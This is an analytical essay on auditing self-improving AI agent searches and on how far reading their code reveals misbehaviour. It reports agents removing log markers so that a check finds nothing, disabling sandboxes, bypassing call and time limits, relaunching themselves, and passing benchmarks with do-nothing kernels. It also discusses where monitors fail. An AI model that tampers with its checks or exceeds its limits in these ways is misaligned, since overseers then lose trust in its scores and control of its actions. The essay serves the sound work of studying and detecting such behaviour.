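- **Which tools are within reach.** A model can't send an email through a harness that gives it no means of doing so. This helps most when the tools are narrow. If one of them is a shell, which runs any command typed into it, the list of tools says little, and the limits have to come from the machine or container in which the agent runs.
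- **Where data may flow.** A reader can establish that a piece of text has no route to a certain prompt or tool, as with the two expert reviews that the ARC agent overwrites. Some designs enforce such rules in code.
- **Which checks the agent always or never makes.** The ARC agent never tries its final program on the example puzzles, whatever the model writes.

These are mostly statements about what an agent can do, and its actual behaviour within those limits usually depends on the model. A reader can't tell from the code alone what the model will write, which tool it will choose or what input it will give that tool. If the agent runs code that the model writes during the task, as the ARC agent does up to 21 times per puzzle, part of the program doesn't exist when the auditor reads it.

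Prompts are easy to misjudge because they are part of the harness and look like rules. The instruction "Do not delete any files" is easy to read, but its effect depends on whether the model follows it. Withholding every tool that could delete a file works even if the model does not follow instructions. An auditor who finds a safeguard in the code should first check whether it is an instruction to the model or a limit that the code enforces.

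### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits what automated code analysis can determine about a program's behaviour. It concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever returns a forbidden output, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. For any program $P$, we can write a new one that runs $P$, discards its result, and then returns the forbidden output. The new program returns that output exactly when $P$ finishes, so we could use the procedure to decide whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

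The theorem applies to a search over unrestricted Python, so nobody can build an automatic auditor that correctly settles such a question for every agent the search could express. But people and tools can still analyse many particular programs, as the limit on the ARC agent's calls shows. A checking tool can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know", or by accepting only programs in a restricted form, such as those whose loops all have fixed limits.

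For most agents, the size of the model is a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. A model with fixed parameters and a maximum length for its input and output can produce only finitely many replies to finitely many prompts. In principle someone could check them all, but there are far too many. Kohler and colleagues ran formal checks on very small neural networks, such as whether a policy could ever choose a certain action within a certain range of situations. The checks took longer as the networks grew, in line with earlier theoretical work showing that checking time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The largest networks they checked had two layers of 16 units. They also point out that nobody knows how to write a set of questions that covers every risk, so even with a fast and perfect checker, an auditor would still have to decide what to ask.

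### Same code, different model

Two of the papers on code-based agent search include an experiment that isolates the model's contribution by replacing the model in finished agents and leaving the code unchanged. All the models are now old, so the scores are useful only for comparison with one another.

Hu and colleagues found their ARC agents with GPT-3.5 and then ran them with three other models. These are the percentages of puzzles solved by two of the discovered agents and by the hand-designed Self-Refine agent:

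| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |
| Self-Refine (hand-designed) | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |

Moving the agent with the scrambled feedback (first row) from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet added 25 percentage points, and moving it to Claude Haiku removed almost nine. Changing the code had a smaller effect that depended on the model. This agent was seven points ahead of Self-Refine with GPT-3.5, but the two were level with Claude Sonnet, given margins of error of about 5.5 points each. The agent in the second row consistently beat the hand-designed ones after the transfer, as Hu and colleagues write of the discovered agents in general, but the one that had looked best during the search did not.

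In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects. On 200 tasks, they compared the simple agent the search started from with the best agent it found. The search had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Agent | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 23.0 | 19.0 |
| Best discovered agent | 33.0 | 59.5 |

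The new code added 10 points with o3-mini and about 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the model made no clear difference to the starting agent's score, since a four-point gap on 200 tasks could easily be chance, but it changed the discovered agent's score by 26.5 points.

The value of an agent's code depends on the model it calls, so these tables can't be used to assign a fixed share of the behaviour to each, such as 60% to the model. On ARC, the best agent's advantage over Self-Refine disappeared with the strongest model. On SWE-bench, the advantage of the discovered code was four times as large with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with o3-mini.

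The scores also understate how much the behaviour changed. A gap of 26.5 points means that the outcome differed on at least 53 of the 200 tasks, but on the others the agent may have reached the same result by different steps or failed in different ways. Neither experiment measured safety, where code and model can also interact. For example, a workflow that makes several attempts can discard the model's refusals.

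When someone replaces the model an agent calls, only some of an auditor's findings still hold. The ARC agent's limit on calls holds for all four models, but any conclusion about how the agent tends to behave has to be checked again, even if the harness hasn't changed.

### Are agents built from readable parts safer?

The safety claim for code-based agent search resembles a broader argument about agents built around language models, made by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. In the agents they discuss, the harness stores goals, observations and plans as ordinary text and gives this text to the model when the agent must decide what to do. People can therefore read an agent's goals and change them by editing a sentence. The paper contrasts these agents with ones trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, whose goals are hidden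 in their parameters and may differ from what the designers intended.

The argument is strong as a comparison between those two kinds of system. Auditors can at least inspect a written plan, and in many agents the plan does affect the next step. But relying on the text is safe only if it drives the behaviour. Behaviour also depends on how the model interprets a stated goal, and the model may have tendencies from its training that aren't written in the harness. The harness itself can break the link between text and behaviour, as the ARC agent's scrambled feedback shows. The contrast between the two kinds of system has weakened too, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train many of the language models that agents call.

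Another reply is that the readable part may shrink. A capable model can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes without a harness that prescribes these steps. The starting agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine already worked this way. It had one prompt and two tools, a shell and a file editor, and the model chose its own action at every step. In outline, such an agent needs only a loop:

```
repeat until the model asks for no more tools:
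    reply = model(task, everything so far)
    run the tool that the reply asks for
    add the result to everything so far
```

A reader can understand this loop in a minute and still be able to predict almost nothing about what the agent will do. With two tools and 30 steps, the agent can use the tools in about a billion different orders ($2^{30}$), before counting the different inputs the model could write for each call. By contrast, the number of calls that the ARC agent completes on a puzzle can take only six values.

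There is some evidence that thin harnesses are enough for strong models. The stronger models did better on ARC with a simpler agent. In 2025 the group behind SWE-bench released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines and a shell as its only tool. With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved about 65% of the tasks in the benchmark's human-checked version, a result that had required much more complex agents not long before.

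Other results suggest that the harness still matters. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the thin starting agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine solved less than a third as many tasks as the more elaborate one, and the sixfold gap that Lee and colleagues cite also comes from changing only the harness. So it's too early to conclude that better models make the harness unimportant. Whether they do probably depends on the task and on how well the thin version is designed.

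For auditing, the amount of code matters less than what the code controls. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements made the agent follow a set sequence of steps, such as making several attempts and having a model pick the best. Others gave the model better tools, for example by letting it view part of a file or replace a single passage instead of the whole file. Better tools add code to the harness without making the agent's next action easier to predict.

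Thin harnesses have a clear advantage for a reader because they contain fewer places for ordinary bugs. For example, an agent that never merges comments from several reviewers has no merging code that could scramble them. But a thin harness also leaves fewer of the agent's decisions written down before it runs. If the model has a shell and chooses every step itself, the firmest limits on the agent come from its surroundings. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, these limits were an isolated environment and a strict time limit on each run.

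## Has reading the code exposed misbehaviour in practice?

The best-documented success, and the strongest case for the safety claim, comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own harness. In a side experiment, one agent earned a perfect score by disabling the check that the score relied on, and the researchers could point to the lines of code that did it.

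### A perfect score without a cure

The experiment started from a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, without calling any tool. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues print a log in which the model's output shows six tests of a change to Django, a web framework, all passing in 0.001 seconds. The output includes an explanation of why such speed is to be expected, but none of the tests had run. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a web page by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, such logs then became part of the agent's input, and the agent carried on as if its changes had passed. Nobody could have found this fault by reading the harness, because the harness is the same whether the model calls a tool or makes up the result.

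The researchers then used the search to try to remove the fault. It ran for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three programming tasks. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool use. It could earn up to one more point for using tools in every model call, but only if the log was clean, so the highest possible average was 2.

To detect invented tool use, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran, and a checking function searched the model's own text for them. Only the harness was supposed to write the markers, so a marker in the model's text meant the model had imitated a tool call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions while the agents modified their own code.

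Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. In outline, the second one removed the lines that start with a minus and added the lines that start with a plus:

```
- add to log: USED_MARKER, tool name
- add to log: INPUT_MARKER, tool input
- add to log: RESULT_MARKER, tool result
+ # Use structured format instead of text markers
+ add to log: "tool_invocation", name, input, result
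```

The new log holds the same information in a tidier form, but it no longer contains any markers for the model to imitate, so the check would find nothing even if the model kept inventing tool calls. The comment describes the edit accurately, and a reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might well approve it. The code doesn't show whether the edit was an attempt to beat the check or a clumsy tidying-up, but it counts as harness tampering either way.

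Agent 96 scored 1.67, one point short of full marks over the three tasks, and Zhang and colleagues judge that it did so without objective hacking. Its ancestors first improved how tool calls were logged. The search then tried several fixes in this lineage, such as deleting a supposed tool call from the model's text when no tool had run.

Both agents changed what ended up in the log. Agent 96's lineage removed false reports, while agent 114 removed what the check searched for. A reader has to know how the check works to tell these changes apart, and the checking functions were not in the code that the agents could see.

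Zhang and colleagues also found that objective hacking was less frequent when they hid the checking functions, though they give no numbers. Hiding the functions didn't eliminate the problem, since Agent 114 got around the check without seeing it.

### How much did the readable code help?

Sakana AI credits the detection to "a transparent, traceable lineage of every change". This explanation has merit. The edit is short, and comparing it with the earlier version shows how agent 114 got its score. If the search had retrained the model instead, the researchers might still have noticed invented tool calls in the logs, but they could not have traced them to specific lines of code.

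But the conditions were very favourable for an audit. The researchers had designed the markers and the check and had explicitly forbidden this edit, so they knew in advance what a violation would look like. They could have found it by searching each new version for the markers' names. The lineage was only two modifications long, and a perfect score so early was a good reason to look at this agent first.

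Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers "in some cases", and the paper prints one of these cases. Neither source reports how many agents' code the researchers read or how many hacks they found by other means, so nobody can estimate what share of such edits a reader would catch.

A simple automatic test could also have caught agent 114 without anyone reading the code. The evaluator could have made the agent run a real tool and checked whether a marker appeared in the log. Agent 114 would have failed that test.

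### Sandboxes disabled "for efficiency"

An earlier system provides a count, which the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment lacks. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that prompts a model for improved versions of some code and returns the best one. They then applied this improver to its own code. The improver is a harness in the sense used here, and each round produces a new one.

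The researchers gave the improver a sandbox, a restricted environment for running generated code. The improver could switch it off by changing one setting from "True" to "False". The researchers generated 10,000 independent revisions with each of two models and searched the text for the setting with the value "False" and for "exec(", a Python command that runs code directly. They then repeated the test with a comment in the starting code that said not to change the setting.

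| Model | Unsandboxed programs per 10,000 | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 17 |

The counts were slightly higher with the warning, though the differences could easily be chance. When Zelikman and colleagues read the models' plans, they found nothing overtly malicious. In every comment that discussed removing the sandbox, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar. In the example they print, the comment next to the disabled sandbox reads "Use more efficient scoring mechanism", so a reader who relied on comments would have missed that the sandbox was disabled.

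Because the count depends on the two strings, it would miss a program that stored "False" in a variable first or used a different command to run code. It would also include a harmless program that happened to contain "exec(". Zelikman and colleagues call the methods these models used simplistic and easy to detect.

Some programs also bypassed the starting program's limits on how often an improver could call the model and the scoring function. Most early programs kept to these limits, but when the researchers did not strictly enforce them, the programs that ignored them scored better, so the search selected those. Revisions often removed the written limits as a "simplification". At least one program tried to create a second copy of the model interface with higher limits.

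One fault showed up as an impossible number. The scoring code compared a list of predictions with a list of correct labels, counted the matches and divided by the number of test items, $n$. Some revised programs returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the reported "accuracy" came out at over 1000%. This can happen if the predictions form a column and the labels a row, because Python's standard numerical library then compares every prediction with every label. That makes $n^2$ comparisons instead of $n$. If half of them match, the result is

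$$\frac{n^2/2}{n} = \frac{n}{2}$$

With 30 test items, the accuracy would be 15, or 1500%. This is obviously wrong without reading the code, but reading the code is the quickest way to find out why.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports similar incidents in a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. In one run, the system added a command to its experiment file that relaunched the system, and processes kept multiplying until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a checkpoint at every update step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In some cases, when an experiment ran over its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

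Anyone watching the computer could notice the effects of the first two incidents, and the code then showed the cause. The edits to the time limit are better evidence that reading the code helps, because a successful edit might have no visible effect except a longer run. But the paper gives the frequency of these incidents only as "one run", "another run" and "some cases", which isn't enough to calculate a rate.

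### What the developers' own inspections found

Besides reading the generated code, ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine both ran it in isolation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Zhang and colleagues also limited the agents' network access, monitored scores and code changes, kept a full record so that they could undo any change, and did not deploy the agents in real development work. They also released the model output logs, so other people can check more than the code.

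Zhang and colleagues found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior", and Sakana AI reports that the changes it reviewed were only about improving coding ability. The ADAS researchers inspected programs by hand, but in their safety discussion they don't list any findings or say how many programs they read.

These results are reassuring about crude sabotage, such as a program that deletes files, but less informative about objective hacking. Agent 114's edit was not malicious in any ordinary sense, so a reviewer could see it and still truthfully report no malicious behaviour.

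A clean result from a small sample also can't rule out rare problems. If a share $p$ of generated programs misbehave, and each does so independently, the chance that $n$ programs include no case at all is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If programs misbehave at the rate Zelikman and colleagues measured for GPT-4 ($p = 0.0042$), a run of 30 programs, the usual length of an ADAS search, has an 88% chance of containing no misbehaviour. The chance is 71% for the 80 agents of a main Darwin Gödel Machine run. Even if one program in ten misbehaved, a run of 30 would have about a 4% chance of containing no cases. These figures are only illustrative, because the rate comes from a different task and agents in one lineage inherit each other's code. They also assume that the reader catches every case, which is doubtful given the faults in the ADAS agent for the ARC puzzles. Other researchers re-examined the same systems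 in 2026, as the next section describes.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI released a system with publicly available code. Its makers said they had checked it, but an outside user found a serious fault they had missed. The system, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), used an evolutionary search to write *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips. The finished kernels do not call a model. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with that of a reference program and measured how much faster the kernel ran. The researchers reported speed-ups on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median of 1.52 times on those tasks and 50 times or more on a few operations.

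In a correction to its report, Sakana AI credits a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to identify that the system had found a way to "cheat". A memory exploit in the evaluation code had allowed some kernels to avoid the correctness check. The company writes in the revised report that this happened in "a small percentage of cases", while its earlier public statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), used the phrase "a number of cases". Sakana AI then changed the evaluator to close the loophole.

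The correction doesn't explain the exploit in detail, but researchers have described a very similar one in KernelBench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that KernelBench ran the reference program before the generated kernel, so the correct answer could still be in the chip's memory when the kernel started. If the kernel was given the same memory for its output and wrote nothing to it, the evaluator would read the old answer and mark it correct. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers, lists do-nothing kernels that pass this way among the common hacks.

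A kernel that does no work should look odd to a specialist who reads it, especially if it is also very fast. But it is hard to know which kernels to read. The released archive holds 30,615 kernels, and 17,481 of them passed the correctness check. Reading just those that passed, at ten minutes each, would take about 2,900 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

In the same revised report, Lange and colleagues write that they sanity-checked their top kernels for accuracy and for "the qualitative absence of exploitative/trivial CUDA code". It is unclear from the report whether they did this before the correction, in which case the check missed the problem, or only afterwards, in which case they published the first results without it.

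The case also partly supports openness. The outside user could test the kernels because the company had published them, and the fault came to light within days. Outsiders could have checked much less from a table of speed-ups alone. But according to the correction, the user helped to *test* the kernels, so running them probably mattered at least as much as reading them.

The problem went beyond one exploit. In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a new version of the system. Its average speed-up on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times, but this fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with known flaws. Some cheating kernels showed fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. A very large gain is a good reason to read that kernel before the others, but it doesn't prove cheating, because some of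 the benchmark's reference programs are so inefficient that a legitimate kernel can easily beat them.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a later review of part of the original archive by a language model. For each of 57 tasks, the model read the kernels that had passed, starting with the fastest, until it found one it could accept. It read 450 kernels and accepted one for each of 52 tasks. It rejected the other 398 either for gaming the test or for only calling existing library functions.

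For five tasks, the model rejected every passing kernel in the archive. The archive has about 70 passing kernels per task on average, so those five tasks alone could account for some 350 of the rejections. The rejections therefore don't show that almost nine in ten kernels in the archive were bad.

### What led people to the faults

In most of these cases, people learned where to look from something other than the code. The AI Scientist filled up a disk, and the Self-Taught Optimizer reported an accuracy above 100%. In the marker and sandbox experiments, the researchers had put a named item into the code and could check whether it was still there. An outside user tested the CUDA kernels. The code was most useful once someone suspected a problem and wanted to know the cause.

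None of these sources reports a case in which someone found misbehaviour by reading ordinary-looking agent code with no particular rule or symptom in mind. The closest case is the program that tried to create a second model interface with higher limits. Zelikman and colleagues apparently found it by reading the code, without an impossible number or planted string to alert them, but they were looking for attempts to get around limits they had set.

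Some newer systems use suspicious results to decide what people should read. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, holds back any self-modification whose gain exceeds a set threshold until someone has reviewed it. Such a rule might well have stopped agent 114. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* instead evaluates code on a separate set of realistic tasks. A score that rises on the tasks the agent can see but not on the others is a sign of hacking, whatever the code looks like.

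Reading the code only when a result looks suspicious misses many hacks, because their results are believable. In the 2026 kernel study, one detector flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the chip's calculated physical limit. It rarely flagged any, because most of the cheating kernels were not that fast. A model that read the code of every attempt flagged many more. In one configuration with GPT-5.2, including the cheating kernels raised the average speed-up from 2.85 times to 5.34 times.

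So systematic reading can find hacks that the scores do not reveal, at least when a model does the reading and its judgements are correct. In that study, the reviewing model had the reference program and an analysis of the work a legitimate kernel would have to do. These specified exactly what the kernel was supposed to compute, so the model could look for a skipped step or a fixed answer.

Most agents have no reference program. For an ADAS agent, the closest substitute is the meta agent's own description of the design.

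## What have systematic audits of released search runs found?

An auditor with no reference program can still check each change to a harness against rules that every harness should follow, such as recording scores honestly. A September 2026 study did this for four systems whose developers had released material from their runs: ADAS, AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. It used a language model to check the changes one iteration at a time, and the model flagged harness tampering in all four systems. In ADAS, it flagged at least one case in 84.6% of iterations. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine had earlier reported no harmful behaviour in their system. A good part of this gap is probably due to differences in what the two groups counted, though the developers may also have missed many cases.

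### Where an edit sits and which rule it breaks

The researchers classify each tampering edit by its *functional role*, the part of the harness it sits in, and its *obligation*, the rule it breaks. The five roles include execution, recording and evaluation. The seven obligations include authorization (roughly, changing only what one is allowed to change), provenance (results can be traced to their source), completeness (nothing is missing), representational fidelity (records match what happened) and procedural integrity (required steps actually take place).

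One example is an edit that overwrites the recorded accuracy with 1.0. In outline:

```
- results["accuracy"] = correct / total
+ results["accuracy"] = 1.0
```

An auditor labeling this edit has to identify the part of the harness it changes and the obligation it breaks. That obligation is presumably representational fidelity, since the record no longer matches what happened.

A model might write this line to cheat, or as a placeholder that it left in by mistake. Harness tampering includes both cases, so a high tampering rate doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of cheating.

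### Testing the auditors on planted edits

Before auditing real runs, the researchers measured how well various models could spot tampering. They planted extra edits in real code changes from self-improving agents and matched each tampering edit with a benign one. For the example above, the benign edit might round the accuracy to three decimal places. Each model received the combined change and the earlier versions of every file the change touched.

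The test had two parts. In the classification task (1,765 samples), the researchers pointed the auditor to specific lines and asked whether they were tampering and, if so, what kind. In the localization task (1,801 samples), the auditor had to find the tampering edits in the whole change, which is closer to a real audit.

Claude Opus 5 did best at classification, with 90.4% accuracy. The weakest auditor managed 53.7%. Localization separated the models much more, with the share of planted edits found ranging from 24.8% to 86.7%. Three of the localization results show the trade-off between finding tampering and raising false alarms:

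| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Benign edits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | about 10% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, after extra training | 83.4% | 81.2% |

Claude Opus 5 also had a false alarm rate of about 10%. The extra training raised the small Qwen model's detection rate from 48.2%, but its main effect was to make the model flag nearly everything.

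All the auditors were much worse at naming the role and the obligation than at noticing that something was wrong. The scoring explains some of this gap, because an auditor that missed an edit also got zero for naming its kind. But someone debugging an edit needs to know what is wrong with it, and a wrong explanation may lead them to fix the wrong thing.

The researchers also tried fastText, a simple classifier that relies on the words in a text. It was right 56.2% of the time, little better than guessing. An edit's vocabulary is therefore almost no help in identifying tampering, at least when each tampering edit is paired with a benign one. Zelikman and colleagues could catch disabled sandboxes with a text search because they knew which setting to look for, but that method won't extend to tampering in general.

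### What the auditor reported in real runs

The researchers used GPT 5.6 Luna for the field audit, which cost about 3% as much as Sol on the localization task. They gave it the main runs from each paper, leaving out the baselines and ablations, and called it once for each search iteration.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Findings in the final best agent (average) |
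|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | unknown |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |

The last column counts findings anywhere in the agent's ancestry that were still active at the end. The researchers couldn't calculate it for ADAS because the released files don't contain enough information to reconstruct each agent's ancestry. There may not be a single line of descent, since the meta agent receives the whole archive each time it writes a new agent. So an auditor can't always tell where a fault in ADAS came from, even though they can read every program.

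The kinds of finding also differed. In Hyperagents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation code, and in ADAS, 42% concerned execution. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the most notable concentration was in recording (30%). Agent 114's missing markers were also a recording problem, but that agent came from a side experiment and was presumably not in the audit. AFlow's few findings were mostly about evaluation and provenance.

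The audit also covered ScientistOne, an automated research system that doesn't rewrite its own harness but changes its workspace and shared settings. Luna flagged tampering in 29.6% of ScientistOne's iterations. Some of the reported tampering therefore comes from letting a model edit files at all, whether or not a search selects the results.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, some findings entered the ancestry within the first ten iterations and stayed until the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations, so inspecting only the latest change would miss them. Their persistence doesn't show that selection favours tampering, because harmless edits also stay in a codebase until a later edit removes them. Showing an effect of selection would require comparing how long tampering and harmless edits survive.

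### How many of the findings are real?

The real edits have no verified labels, so nobody knows how many of the 757 findings in the table are correct. Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted benign edits. If an iteration contains ten benign edits and no tampering, and Luna's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.937^{10} \approx 48\%$$

False alarms alone could produce AFlow's figure at this error rate if each iteration contained about 3 benign edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine's figure would require about 15 per iteration, Hyperagents' about 20 and ADAS's about 29. AFlow usually adjusts prompts and the connections between ready-made operators, while ADAS writes a new program every time, so some of the difference between the systems may reflect how much new code Luna read.

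False positives might also explain the final agents' averages of 3.5 and 5.2 findings. If each benign edit has a 6.3% chance of being flagged, about 56 benign edits would produce 3.5 findings on average, and about 83 would produce 5.2. An agent built through several dozen modifications could easily include that many.

The share of an audit's alarms that are correct also depends on how common tampering is. For Luna, this share would be about 92% in the planted test, which had equal numbers of tampering and benign edits. It would fall to about 75% if one in five edits outside the test were tampering, and to about 38% if one in twenty were.

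However, random false alarms don't explain the ADAS results very well. If an average of 1.12 findings per iteration were scattered at random, about a third of the iterations would have none. Only 15% had none, so the findings are spread more evenly than chance would predict. Luna seems to flag something that appears in nearly every ADAS program. It could be a real fault that the framework or the prompt encourages, or a harmless habit that Luna wrongly flags every time. The rates can't distinguish between these, but a person could probably do so by spending an afternoon reading a few dozen of the findings.

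The numbers could also be too low. Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering. Its false alarm rate on real runs may also be below 6.3%, because the benign edits in the test were paired with tampering edits and may have looked more suspicious than ordinary code.

The researchers inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand, and the details and further case studies are in a supplement. A firm estimate of the share of findings that are real would require several people to label a random sample without seeing Luna's reasons. With 200 labelled findings, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. Until then, it seems best to treat 84.6% as the share of ADAS iterations worth checking again, and to put little weight on the exact ranking.

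### What is there to tamper with if people control the score?

In ADAS, the meta agent writes only the "forward" function. Hu and colleagues explain in the notes to their code that the function that runs and scores each agent, "evaluate_forward_fn", is in their own search script. An ADAS agent has no accuracy record to overwrite unless it uses Python tricks to reach outside the "forward" function. The example that best illustrates the taxonomy is therefore nearly impossible in ADAS, the system with the highest tampering rate.

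The agent can still break obligations inside its own workflow, and several faults in the ARC agent arguably count as breaches. The lost expert reviews look like a breach of completeness, the scrambled "Structured Feedback" misrepresents its contents, and the final program goes untested. It is unclear whether Luna flagged these faults. None of them raises the score by deceiving the evaluator, and at least the first two probably make the agent worse, so most programmers would call them bugs.

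"Tampering" is therefore a misleading word for much of what an auditor is likely to find in ADAS. But if many of these findings are bugs, they still count against the claim that searching in code makes agents easier to debug, because most discovered agents would contain a visible fault that neither the meta agent's two rounds of review nor the search removed.

The evaluation findings in Hyperagents are harder to interpret. The agents can't edit the official evaluator, and according to documentation on Mintlify, the system strips out the meta agent's changes to the evaluation code. If these limits held, most of the evaluation findings can't be cases where an agent succeeded in changing the official score.

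Many of the flagged cases may concern evaluation code that the agents wrote for themselves. Hyperagents (Zhang and colleagues) shows a "PerformanceTracker" that one agent added to record its scores and calculate whether they were improving. Another agent added a check for one-sided predictions, which found that a version of the paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers with an accuracy of 49%. After a correction, the accuracy rose to 63%. Such tools can be useful, and an agent that builds them will have more evaluation code for an auditor to flag.

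Inaccurate notes can also do harm without changing the official score, because the meta agent reads its notes when it decides what to change next. In one run, the notes recorded that iteration 66 had accepted 94% of papers and reached only 52% accuracy. The agent then rewrote the reviewer's instructions to make rejection the default in borderline cases. If the notes had been wrong, the agent would have corrected a problem that didn't exist. A tracker that drops bad results is therefore a problem, but a different one from a forged benchmark score, and the overall tampering rate counts both together.

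An audit of the agents' edits can also miss faults in the researchers' part of the system. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found and patched a flaw in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents code that had accidentally left hidden tests and reference solutions accessible in the task repository's history.

AFlow's low tampering rate also needs a caveat. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) describes new runs of ADAS and AFlow, adapted to design agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. On one task, SmartWay, AFlow's best agent scored 0.430 during the search and 0.387 when the researchers reran it, ahead of 0.337 for ADAS and 0.310 for a third method, KDLoop. But AFlow's design relied on leaked information about the evaluation, so its lead is weak evidence that the design was better. The tasks were different and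 AFlow was modified, so the result doesn't contradict the field audit. It suggests, though, that restricting the search space isn't enough to stop a search from exploiting an evaluator that leaks information.

### Did the edits fix what they were meant to fix?

The released logs can also be used to test whether a system's written reasons for its changes predict their effects. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the six public runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In most iterations, the system picks one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model reads the log of that failure and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent implements it. The archive therefore pairs these changes with the failures that prompted them, so it reads like a debugging history.

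If the failure really guided the change, the new agent should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Let $Y$ be 1 for each task that the new agent solves and 0 otherwise. The measure for one change prompted by failure $e$ is

$$d = Y(e) - \text{average of } Y \text{ over the parent's other failures}$$

The system chose $e$ at random, so $d$ should average zero if the choice made no difference. The method adapts an idea from Luria and Delbrück, who tested whether mutations in bacteria respond to the conditions that select them.

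Of 145 changes that could be tested, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected by chance. New agents solved the task that had prompted the change 8.3% of the time and other tasks the parent had failed 11.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be noise. If seeing a failure had raised the chance of fixing it by eight percentage points, the analysis would have had an 89% chance of detecting the effect, but it could have missed an increase of a point or two.

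This is partly because the system prompts for improvements that aren't specific to the task, to keep agents from overfitting. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A change like this may be excellent and still score zero on this measure, if it helps with all failures equally. But a change that removes the cause of one failure should usually fix that failure more often than randomly chosen ones, and He's analysis found no sign of this.

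The changes also helped less on average than one would expect from the rising scores. On SWE-bench, a typical change in the main run fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. To test whether selection could explain the rising scores, He simulated the run with a mix of good and bad changes whose true effects averaged zero, and chose among them using the system's own rules. The median best score in the simulations was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Because the simulation used estimates from the same run, it shows only that selection could explain the rise and doesn't rule out other explanations.

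The lineage still gives an auditor an accurate record of what changed and in what order, but the proposals attached to it are much less reliable as explanations. In these runs, an auditor who read "this agent failed on task X, so it added tool Y" would usually be wrong to conclude that tool Y helped with task X.

Goals written by people gave somewhat more predictable results. The system sometimes told the agent to fix a specific problem, such as finishing a task without changing any code. Among descendants tested on at least 50 tasks, every working one with such a goal had the problem less often than its parent. But some descendants did not work. Across all attempts, including those, the advantage over other changes was ten percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

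### Scores can be wrong when the code is clean

A search can also record false progress without any tampering. If it keeps a new agent whenever that agent scores higher than the current one, it will keep some that were merely lucky, because scores are noisy, and later rounds will build on them. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports experiments in which the gains recorded during agent searches grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 percentage points. When the researchers measured the same agents again, the gains were between +0.4 and −3.2 points. An auditor could read all of the agents' code without finding a fault that explains the difference.

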